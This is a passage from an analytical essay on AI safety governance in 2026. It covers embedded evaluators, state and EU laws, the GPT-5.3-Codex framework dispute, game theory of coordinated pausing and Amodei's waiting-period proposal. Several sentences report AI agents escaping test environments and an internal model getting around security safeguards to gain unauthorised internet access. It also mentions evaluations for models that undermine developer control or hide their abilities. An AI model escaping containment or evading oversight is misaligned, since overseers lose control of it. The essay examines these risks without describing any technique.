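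Anthropic went further in October, when it announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had begun giving a METR team "employee-like access". It also wants its evaluators to hold no equity in the company. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six people work in Anthropic's offices with access similar to that of its own risk assessment teams. It also reports that Anthropic can't veto their findings but can require redactions in categories agreed beforehand, and that Anthropic decides what falls into those categories.

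Anthropic likened the evaluators to resident bank examiners. But bank examiners work for a regulator that can restrict what the bank does, and METR has no such power.

Readers have not always seen more when evaluators had better access. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) drew only on the company's internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed its publication under the terms then in force, but it redacted nothing. When METR later studied how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, Anthropic had no veto over the risk findings but redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing confidential information that could help other developers move faster. This is plausible, since evaluators with more access see more confidential information that they cannot publish.

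METR could at least disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether its findings depended on them. It could also disagree publicly, as it did about whether Anthropic's July models might have crossed the threshold for AI research. Readers know that METR disagreed but can't check most of its reasons.

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised similar employee-like access in September. On 16 November, OpenAI named four assessors in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Their terms of access vary, and some are much narrower than his promise.

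Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six working inside OpenAI for four months. The team will examine whether models try to undermine their developer's control, and whether anyone could detect the reasoning behind such an attempt. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the publication terms. OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential information, but it may not request redactions simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish what it learns from talking to employees unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to attest, Apollo may say so.

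The pilot described in Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* is smaller still. Transluce has six weeks to examine how well OpenAI tests its models for deception and similar behaviour, and it takes no payment. It can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, which is a drawback because the commitments are increasingly about such models. It also says its access isn't comparable to an employee's. However, it can report which of its requests for access OpenAI refused.

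METR's assignment covers OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far, and METR can set its own priorities within it. Goodfire, which studies how models work internally, will report mainly to OpenAI's researchers. Mowshowitz thinks this looks a lot like contract work, though he welcomes the help.

In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, complained that only two of the assessors seemed able to talk to employees and that none had access to OpenAI's internal Slack messages. She said interviews matter because employees tell evaluators what they are missing. OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for this kind of work and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors. Assessors can also ask to talk to employees OpenAI has not approved in advance.

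A data monitoring committee sees interim results that the sponsor does not, in time to recommend a stop. Anthropic's evaluators, by comparison, see roughly what its own risk teams can already see. METR published its review of the July models in November, when a recommendation to pause them would have been of little use.

The evaluators' one advantage is that they can go to the public. A clinical trial's monitoring committee can keep its deliberations private because the sponsor will eventually need a regulator to accept the trial. An AI developer usually needs no such approval, so publicity is an evaluator's main source of leverage.

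One part of the Transluce pilot comes closer to the medical arrangement. Transluce will give its complete, unredacted findings to OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, which has the power to halt a release. But Transluce will judge the quality of OpenAI's tests, not whether a particular model has crossed a threshold.

Even a well-placed evaluator needs something definite to check. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, worries that talk of verifying and auditing is premature, because companies don't make structured safety claims that anyone could clearly confirm or refute. An auditor could have checked whether Anthropic ran its 2023 tests on time, but not whether Astra's safeguards met OpenAI's unwritten Critical standard.

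### What the laws require

Williams and Freund note that companies' own frameworks, such as Anthropic's, served as a foundation for California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU AI Act. The most relevant European rules are in the Safety and Security chapter of the EU's Code of Practice, a voluntary document that companies can sign to show they comply with the Act.

| | Must have a framework? | Must follow it? | Must stop? | Maximum penalty |
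|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53, from January 2026 | Yes | Yes | Only if its own framework requires it | $1 million per violation |
| RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Yes | Yes | Only if its own framework requires it | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | Yes, under the Code | Yes, under the Code | Yes, under the Code, if the developer finds the risk unacceptable; the Commission can also restrict or withdraw a model | 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

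SB 53's main duties fall on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue that have trained a model using more than 10^26 operations. Such a developer must publish a framework describing its thresholds and safeguards and must comply with it, but it decides almost all of the content itself. The law therefore requires a developer to pause only if its framework commits it to pausing. The developer can also change the framework at any time, provided it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

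Only the attorney general can sue. A $1 million fine is at most 0.2 percent of a covered company's annual revenue, so the main deterrents are publicity and the possibility of fines for several violations.

SB 53 is better at helping people detect a breach. Developers must regularly send the state summaries of the catastrophic risk from using their models internally, and must report critical safety incidents, normally within 15 days. They may not retaliate against staff who work on these risks and report a serious danger, and large developers must provide an anonymous internal channel. These rules give more protection to an engineer who sees a company ignoring its own threshold.

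The computing threshold may leave a serious gap. Anthropic's Kaplan wrote in December 2026 that most of the Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, had used fewer than 10^26 operations. The EU presumes that a model poses systemic risk at 10^25 operations, and can also designate smaller models as posing that risk.

New York's legislature at first went further than California's. The version of the RAISE Act that it passed in June 2025 would have banned developers from deploying a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December on the understanding that amendments would bring it close to SB 53. The amendments removed the ban and reduced the fines. New York kept a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents, which is shorter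 than California's, and created an office to oversee developers.

The European rules come closest to a stopping rule. Under the Code, a developer must define in advance the level of risk it will accept, and may proceed with development, release or use only if it judges the risk acceptable. Otherwise, it must first reduce the risk, which may mean withholding or withdrawing the model. The developer still sets and applies the criteria, so the Code shares the main weakness of the voluntary frameworks. But the European Commission can review the framework, test the model itself and, since August 2026, impose fines. For a company with $20 billion in annual sales, the maximum fine is $600 million.

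Anthropic, Google and OpenAI signed the Code, but Meta refused to. A company that hasn't signed must still assess and reduce systemic risks under the Act, and must show the Commission another way it does this. Reuters reported on 4 December, citing Bloomberg, that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI as soon as that month, after both disclosed that their AI agents had escaped test environments.

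### A test case: GPT-5.3-Codex

An early test of SB 53 came five weeks after it took effect. On 5 February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model and the first it treated as having High capability in cybersecurity. It was also the first model to pass OpenAI's thresholds on all three of its cyber evaluations, which covered professional hacking puzzles, attacks on web applications, and multi-step attacks on a simulated network. OpenAI considered passing all three necessary but not sufficient for High capability, and said in the *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) that it had no definitive evidence the model had reached that level. But because it could no longer rule that out, it applied the associated safeguards against misuse.

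The Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had promised more safeguards than these (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*). The group reads OpenAI's framework as also requiring safeguards against misbehaviour by a High model itself, such as deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding its abilities. OpenAI did not appear to have put these in place before release. If the group is right, OpenAI broke its own framework and therefore state law.

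OpenAI said the group had misread the framework. In its view, the extra safeguards were necessary only when High cyber capability occurred "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to operate independently for extended periods. Its tests had not shown that the model had this ability, and its internal experts, including the Safety Advisory Group, agreed. OpenAI conceded that the framework's wording was ambiguous and said it had clarified its intention in the safety report it released with the model.

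That timing is a problem for OpenAI, because it decided what the rule meant as it was applying it. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, did not find the wording ambiguous. The Midas Project argued that even if the wording was ambiguous, OpenAI should have clarified it before the release.

OpenAI also applied the burden of proof inconsistently. It treated the model as though it might be dangerous on cybersecurity because it couldn't rule this out, but on autonomy it relied on the model's failure to show the ability in substitute tests, while admitting that it had no definitive way to measure autonomy. The Midas Project pointed out that one of OpenAI's less advanced models had already topped benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously. OpenAI credited GPT-5.3-Codex with "sustained, coherent progress across long horizons", although working through a long coding task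 is not the same as operating independently in the world.

None of this establishes a violation. A court would first have to decide what the company's ambiguous framework meant, and it might well accept the company's own reading. The attorney general's office told Nolan that it could not comment on investigations or confirm whether one existed. No public finding or penalty appears to have followed by early December 2026.

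Outsiders could make the allegation only because OpenAI had published both its framework and the model's grade. Tyler Johnston, the Midas Project's founder, thought a violation would be "especially embarrassing" because SB 53 requires so little. A company can choose its own plan and change it as needed, as long as it follows the plan and doesn't lie about it.

### Misleading customers and investors

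SB 53 also prohibits misleading statements about compliance with a framework. Older and more general laws may cover promises that fall outside it.

The Federal Trade Commission can act against deceptive business practices, including statements likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their decisions. It has long used this power against companies that break their published privacy policies. A first case often ends in an order rather than a fine. Facebook accepted such an order over its privacy promises in 2011 and paid $5 billion in 2019 for violating it.

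A deception claim would be easier to bring against a developer that claimed to have safeguards it lacked than against one that broke a promise to pause. For a broken promise, the commission would probably have to show that the company never intended to keep it, or continued to advertise it after deciding not to. Anthropic's open withdrawal of its pledge in February 2026 doesn't fit either description very well, and the competitor clause had made the pledge conditional. The commission would also need to show that the promise mattered to customers, and most people who pay for a chatbot have probably never read its maker's safety framework.

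Investors have stronger remedies against a listed company, and Anthropic is now listed. They can sue over a materially false statement in the documents for a share offering without proving that the company meant to deceive. For later statements, they generally have to prove intent or recklessness, and that the falsehood caused their losses.

Courts distinguish between specific claims and vague aspirations. In 2019, a federal appeals court dismissed a suit against the insurer Cigna because its statements about integrity and compliance were too generic for investors to rely on. In 2023, the mining company Vale agreed to pay $55.9 million to settle charges by the US securities regulator that it had misled investors about the safety of its dams, one of which collapsed and killed 270 people. A developer's claim that a model passed a named test looks more like Vale's statements, and a promise to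 "strongly consider pausing" looks more like Cigna's.

Securities law is an odd way to enforce a pause, though, because it protects shareholders from losses, and shareholders may well profit while a developer quietly ignores its threshold. They would usually have a reason to sue only after the breach became public, perhaps because of an accident.

### Washington in December 2026

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which companies signed with President Trump on 29 September 2026, is voluntary. Signatories pledged, among other things, to work with independent auditors or evaluators, and OpenAI presents its four embedded assessments as part of keeping that pledge. Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) reported on 3 December that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors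 by the end of the month. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due a month later, so the companies may hire auditors before those standards exist.

Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) compares the three major proposals that members of Congress had put forward, none of which was law. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models.

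- Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards.
- Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a developer releases an advanced model.
- The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside companies and let the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow. Most of its measures would take 18 months to start.

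Any of these three bills would let the government block a dangerous model even if the developer had promised nothing, whereas SB 53 lets the state hold a developer only to what it promised.

### Does legal force lead companies to promise less?

If the law holds each company to its written promises, the company with the most detailed ones takes on the most legal risk. Its lawyers will advise it to promise less or to use vaguer wording. OpenAI, for example, defended GPT-5.3-Codex by relying on an ambiguous sentence, and it might not have had that defence if the sentence had been clear.

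There are some signs that developers are separating their legal duties from their voluntary promises. Anthropic has a Frontier Compliance Framework for its legal duties alongside its Responsible Scaling Policy, and OpenAI has a Frontier Governance Framework alongside its Preparedness Framework. A company with two documents can put the minimum in the one the law covers and its more ambitious promises in the other. Whether a state could enforce OpenAI's promise to halt development at the Critical threshold may depend on whether the Preparedness Framework counts as its framework under SB 53.

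Anthropic also dropped its pause pledge eight weeks after SB 53 took effect. The timing is weak evidence that the law influenced the decision, since the company gave other reasons and had already written its separate compliance document. The law can't explain most of the vagueness in these policies, because companies wrote many of them before SB 53 existed.

The argument is fairly strong against laws like SB 53, which enforce a promise without setting its minimum content. It is much weaker against a law that specifies what every framework must contain, because a company can't reduce its legal risk by leaving out the difficult parts. The EU's Code partly does this by requiring developers to define an acceptable level of risk and not to proceed above it.

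Legislators could also reward developers that adopt a precise stopping rule and let an outsider apply it, perhaps with faster approval or some protection from liability. Similarly, a drug trial's sponsor gets an easier final test for accepting a binding futility boundary. The protection would have to end if a developer broke the rule, because otherwise companies would get the reward while remaining free to ignore the rule.

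## Does it help if only one developer stops?

A law like SB 53 can hold a company to its own promise to pause. But a company that pauses alone may just let a less careful rival take the lead, as Anthropic argued when it dropped its pledge. This resembles the prisoner's dilemma, in which two parties each make the choice that is better for them individually and both end up worse off than if they had cooperated.

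### Two developers and a pledge

Suppose two developers each have to decide whether to pause or race. The table gives the value of each outcome to one of them, in arbitrary units. The other faces the same choice with the same values.

| | The other pauses | The other races |
|---|---|---|
| Pause | 3 | 0 |
| Race | 4 | 1 |

If the other developer pauses, racing is worth 4 and pausing is worth 3. If the other races, racing is worth 1 and pausing is worth 0. Racing is better in both cases, so both developers race and get 1, even though each would get 3 if both paused.

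Suppose each developer can now sign a binding pledge to pause only if the other pauses. If both sign, both pause. If only one signs, the other races, so the signatory races too.

| | The other signs | The other refuses |
|---|---|---|
| Sign | 3 | 1 |
| Refuse | 1 | 1 |

Signing is never worse than refusing, and it is better if the other developer also signs. A developer that refuses can no longer get a 4, because a signatory stops only when its rival does. But the commitment must be worded carefully. Two developers that have each promised "I will pause if you pause" can both keep their word while racing, each waiting for the other to go first. It would be safer for both to agree to stop on a set date once both have signed.

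All this assumes that each developer can verify the other's pause, that the pledge holds once pausing becomes expensive, and that no third developer affects the outcome.

If one signatory cheats, it gets 4 and its honest partner gets 0, which is worse than the 1 from refusing. If a developer believes its partner will stop with probability p, signing is worth 3p on average, so it beats refusing only if p is above one-third. This threshold is fairly low only because the example makes a joint pause three times as good as a race. If a joint pause were worth 1.5, the developer would have to be more than two-thirds sure of its partner.

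A third developer that keeps racing could overtake both signatories and leave them with a payoff closer to 0 than to 3. Requiring every developer near the front to sign would prevent this, but a single refusal would then block the agreement. If six developers each have an independent 90 percent chance of signing, the chance that all six sign is only 53 percent (0.9⁶).

The values in the first table may also be wrong. A developer that takes the danger seriously might value racing alone at 2 rather than 4, since winning is worth little to a company that loses control of its model. It would then do better to pause if the others pause, but it would still do better to race if they race. Such developers need a binding contract less than they need good evidence that the others are stopping. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control*, quotes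 OpenAI's leaders as saying they would "rather never build superintelligence" than surrender humanity's control over its future. Even a company that sincerely believes this may race if it expects the others to.

### What can a lone pause achieve?

If only one developer pauses, it delays new capabilities by no more than its lead over its nearest rival. If a developer three months ahead pauses for a year, the rival reaches the same capabilities after about three months, and the other nine months add no further delay. A pause by the second-place developer adds no delay, and it may do harm if a company with weaker safeguards takes its place.

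A short pause may also delay progress by much less than its own length. A model from the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress, suggests that Anthropic's six-week delay to pretraining pushes back the arrival of dangerous capabilities by a median of two or three days, because the company's research continues in the meantime (Lifland, 2026, *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*). Lifland thinks the model slightly underestimates the effect.

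The case for pausing alone therefore depends mostly on how other people react. One hope is that they take it as a warning. A company loses little money by publishing an alarming report, but one that gives up revenue probably believes what it says. In the short story *Anthropic's Pause is the Most Expensive Alarm in Corporate History*, a bank analyst explains that investors worry less about the lost business than about what the pause might mean, such as other companies halting over similar concerns or a change in regulation. Anthropic's losses in the story are $150 billion to $250 billion. The real Anthropic's shares rose when it announced much smaller delays in November.

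Another hope is that rivals will follow the example. Amodei calls this the "Race to the Top" and describes one way it works. When a recruit joins Anthropic because of some responsible practice, he asks the recruit to tell the companies they turned down why. After a few such messages, he writes, other companies almost always become much more interested in the practice.

There is some evidence that companies copy each other's safety measures. OpenAI named its embedded assessors about two months after Anthropic committed to the idea, though the White House accord had also encouraged it. But letting assessors in is a far smaller sacrifice for a company than losing months of training, and the evidence that companies copy each other's pauses is thinner. According to Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*, OpenAI delayed training its most powerful models in September,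 after an internal model got around security safeguards and gained unauthorised internet access. Anthropic's delay to pretraining began in November. Neither company made its delay conditional on the other's, so each left its rival free to train in the meantime.

Amodei concedes that the Race to the Top works best for the leading company, and that being ahead also speeds up the whole field. In a footnote, he adds that a company can still set an example from behind, though less powerfully. Mowshowitz counters that if a company can set an example from second place, it has less reason to race for first. That seems right for a company close behind the leader, but one that fell far behind would probably lose the recruits and customers who make its example matter.

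A lone pause might also pressure governments, because officials would find a company's calls for regulation easier to believe if it had already accepted the disadvantages of slowing down. Lifland similarly thinks an American pause would show China that the United States is serious. No developer has yet tested any of this by pausing long enough to lose its lead.

### Agreements to stop together

Alaga and Schuett worked out an early joint scheme in *Coordinated Pausing* (2023). It has five steps:

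1. Testers evaluate the most advanced models for dangerous capabilities.
2. Each time a model fails, its developer pauses certain research and development.
3. Other developers receive notice of the discovery and pause related work.
4. Researchers analyse the capability, and developers put adequate precautions in place.
5. Developers resume the paused work only if they reach certain safety thresholds.

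The third step distinguishes this from an ordinary safety framework. Because rivals stop too, a company has less reason to avoid finding a dangerous capability. But developers have to accept that a test of another developer's model can halt their own work, and they will probably argue about which of their projects are "related".

Alaga and Schuett describe four versions of a conditional pause. In the first and weakest, pausing is voluntary and depends on public pressure, which would have to outweigh what a developer gains by continuing while others pause. In the second, developers agree to pause under certain conditions. In the third, a single auditor tests every participant's models, and in the fourth, the law requires both the tests and the pause. A shared auditor would help with verification, and a law would make the pledge binding.

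Medicine has a precedent for stopping several companies at once. In 2010, the FDA halted most trials of a class of experimental painkillers, antibodies against nerve growth factor, after some patients suffered serious joint damage. Several companies were developing these drugs separately, and harm in one company's trials was a reason to stop the others' trials. The companies did not have to trust one another, because the FDA could stop them all.

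The Existential Risk Observatory, a Dutch nonprofit, proposed a Conditional AI Safety Treaty in 2024. The signatories, including at least the United States and China, would agree to halt potentially unsafe training within their borders once AI came too close to escaping human control. National AI safety institutes would decide when that point had come. The treaty would address the third-developer problem better than an agreement among companies, since each government could stop every developer in its territory. But its trigger is at least as hard to define as those in the company frameworks, and governments would have to agree on it while competing with one another.

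On 4 June 2026, just over three months after withdrawing its own pledge, Anthropic called for a globally coordinated agreement to temporarily pause, or at least slow, the development of new frontier models, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic calls for global pause in AI development before humans lose control* (2026). It warned that AI systems might soon be able to improve themselves without human oversight. This call is consistent with withdrawing the pledge, since a company can rationally refuse to stop alone and still want everyone to stop together. But Anthropic was asking others to create an agreement, and had not itself signed a pledge that would take effect once its rivals signed too.

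### Amodei's two essays

By September, Anthropic's chief executive wanted a slowdown but still not a halt (Amodei, 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier*). His first reason was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. His second was that a group of AI agents as misaligned as those in the Hugging Face incident, but more capable, could cause catastrophic damage. He worried that within 6 to 12 months such a group might be able to take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers.

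His plan had three steps. First, companies would admit embedded evaluators. Anthropic promised to do this regardless of what its rivals did. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Third, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. The first step helps with the other two because the evaluators inside each company could tell other companies whether that company was keeping to the agreed pace.

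In his second essay, on 30 November, Amodei turned the plan into an outline for legislation. He wants the government to be able to block the release, internal use or training of a model that presents an unacceptable risk to the public. The three bills before Congress would also allow this in some form. In a passage quoted by Lifland, he describes blocking models that reach certain capability thresholds "without corresponding improvements in safety and security". This is an if-then commitment that every company would have to keep, and the government rather than the developer would decide whether the safeguards are good enough.

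Moving the decision to the government removes the disadvantage of stopping alone, at least within one country, but it doesn't make the decision easier. Lifland expects contested judgment calls to be unavoidable given the state of the science, but he would still rather the government made them than the companies. For now, he thinks a cap on the computing power that companies use for AI research is a more promising way to slow down.

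Amodei's other main proposal is a waiting period, initially 60 to 90 days, during which a developer could not use a significantly more capable new model to improve the capabilities of future frontier models. A government agency could lengthen the wait substantially. He compares it to a control rod, which slows the chain reaction in a nuclear reactor. Anthropic is trying a 14-day version on itself. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026) linked the shorter period to investor pressure on AI companies to release new models. Amodei said Anthropic may lengthen its waiting period over time.

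The wait has a practical advantage over a capability threshold, because it applies even if nobody has found anything dangerous, and an embedded evaluator could check it against a calendar. Its weak point is the phrase "significantly greater capabilities", because a developer could improve its models in many small steps, none of them significant by itself, and never have to wait.

Two groups have estimated how long the wait would delay artificial superintelligence (ASI), meaning AI far more capable than people. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, reached a result similar to Lifland's, but both used the AI Futures Project's model, so the results don't independently confirm each other.

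| Wait | Full automation of AI research (Lifland) | Automation of nearly all white-collar work (Lifland) | Superintelligence (Gould and Bostock) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | about 2 weeks | about 4 weeks | 37 days |
| 60 days | about 2 months (for 60 to 90 days) | 3.5 to 5 months (for 60 to 90 days) | 126 days |

The wait delays progress by so little because research continues with the best model already in use, which is only slightly worse than the new one. For the longer wait, Lifland also assumes, generously, that it starts in January 2027 and covers every incremental improvement, so a developer can't avoid it by improving its model in small steps.

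In September, Amodei had written that an extra year or two before models reach critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk. Gould and Bostock point out that his current proposals would not produce that much delay. If the delay grew in proportion to the wait, a year's delay would require a wait of nearly six months (60 × 365 / 126 = 174 days). Even that is probably too short, because the delay per day of waiting falls from 2.6 days for a 14-day wait to 2.1 days for a 60-day wait. The agency in Amodei's proposal could impose a wait of that length, but companies would find it much harder to accept than 60 days.

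### OpenAI's evolving limits

OpenAI published a proposal a few hours after Amodei's second essay. It had already called for complementary national and international standards, common measurements and incident reporting in *Building standards for the next phase of AI*, on 21 September. In the same document, OpenAI listed building an automated AI researcher among its main goals, with people remaining part of the process by which AI improves itself. OpenAI therefore wanted shared rules for a process it also intended to speed up.

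OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, signed by Sam Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, rests on two principles. One is that there should be "evolving limits on how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people". The other is that a developer should have to show its safeguards are sufficient before it passes each capability threshold.

The limit on intelligence goes further than an ordinary if-then commitment. Altman and Brockman argue that people might be unable to control even a perfectly aligned AI if it were vastly beyond human understanding, so good safeguards would not always be enough to justify a more capable model. The limits could loosen as alignment and security techniques improve and as people become more capable.

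The requirement to show safeguards is close to one already in OpenAI's own framework, but it would apply to every leading developer. OpenAI says shared standards are needed so that more cautious developers don't lose out to faster ones, which is the problem in the first table. The company would measure progress partly by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, which its chief scientist had proposed the week before. At the first threshold, developers would mainly have to show that they can reliably monitor what a model is doing.

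Faisal points out that OpenAI gives no timetable and no number for the first threshold, and doesn't say who would set the limits, how anyone would enforce them, or how good monitoring must be to count as sufficient. It also doesn't mention government. Downes (2026), a writer on education and technology, called the proposal "a fancy (though thankfully brief) way of saying there are no limits" in a commentary with the same title.

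That is a little harsh, since critics can hold a company to a ceiling on intelligence that it has publicly accepted. But the proposal in its current form can't work like the pledge in the second table, because a rival that wanted to sign wouldn't know what it had agreed to stop doing, or when.

### Is an American slowdown long enough?

The AI Futures Project supports much of Amodei's plan but thinks it relies too heavily on a domestic slowdown. Lifland argues that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, and that America's lead over China is much shorter than that. A domestic agreement could use up the lead and end before the safety research was finished. The two-company example leaves out a third developer, which in this case is China.

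Lifland proposes instead that the United States pause AI research and development as soon as possible and then try very hard to negotiate an international slowdown. If the talks failed and China seemed determined to race regardless, the United States would resume as slowly as it could without losing, while looking for ways to slow China down. This is a national pause with something like a competitor clause. The United States would risk part of its lead for a limited time in exchange for a chance at a deal.

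AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* accepts that it may be good to start with domestic regulation, even though the group's own long-term plan begins with an international agreement. Amodei's answer on China, as Mowshowitz summarises it, is that the United States has enough of an advantage to take reasonable precautions and can restrain China in other ways, such as chip export controls. That is a good argument for a slowdown of months, but it doesn't show that the United States could safely slow down for the many years Lifland has in mind.

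### Would an agreement be legal?

Alaga and Schuett identify antitrust law as a particular obstacle to coordinated pausing. American law has banned agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade since the Sherman Act of 1890, and an agreement to hold back better products looks a lot like one. A safety motive may not be a defense, since in 1978 the Supreme Court refused to let an engineers' association defend its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that low bids endanger the public.

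Antitrust regulators have good reason to be suspicious of agreements between competitors. In 1969, the US government sued the big American carmakers for agreeing to delay the development of pollution controls, and the companies settled. AI developers could similarly use a safety agreement to avoid expensive competition, or write its terms to favor the companies already ahead.

Amodei acknowledges in his September essay that some useful forms of coordination are "legally challenging" and will need government support. Congress could exempt a pause agreement from antitrust law, or a regulator could impose the same limits on every company without the companies having to agree with each other. An agreement among companies alone is the most exposed to a lawsuit, which makes OpenAI's silence about government a more serious gap.

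### Is pausing undesirable in itself?

Amodei's second essay calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". He gives three reasons: authoritarian states must not build AI first, the technology has great benefits, and he believes it can be built safely. The first reason is an objection to stopping unilaterally, and it has much less force against a verified pause that includes China.

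Any pause would delay the benefits of AI, however many countries join. In September, Amodei wrote that AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years, and that his father had died of a disease that became curable only a few years later. If he is right, a great many people would die because of a year's delay. But a permanent catastrophe would also destroy these benefits, so the harm from delay is a reason to keep a pause as short as safety allows.

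The value of pausing for a year or two depends on what researchers could do with the time. Amodei thinks a pause made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak to show the kinds of misbehaviour that matter. He compares studying them to learning human psychology from experiments on bacteria. He thinks current models are an almost endless source of insight, so an extra year or two could now make a large difference. Lifland doubts that researchers are only a year or two from knowing with high confidence how to align a superintelligent AI, even if AI speeds up their work.
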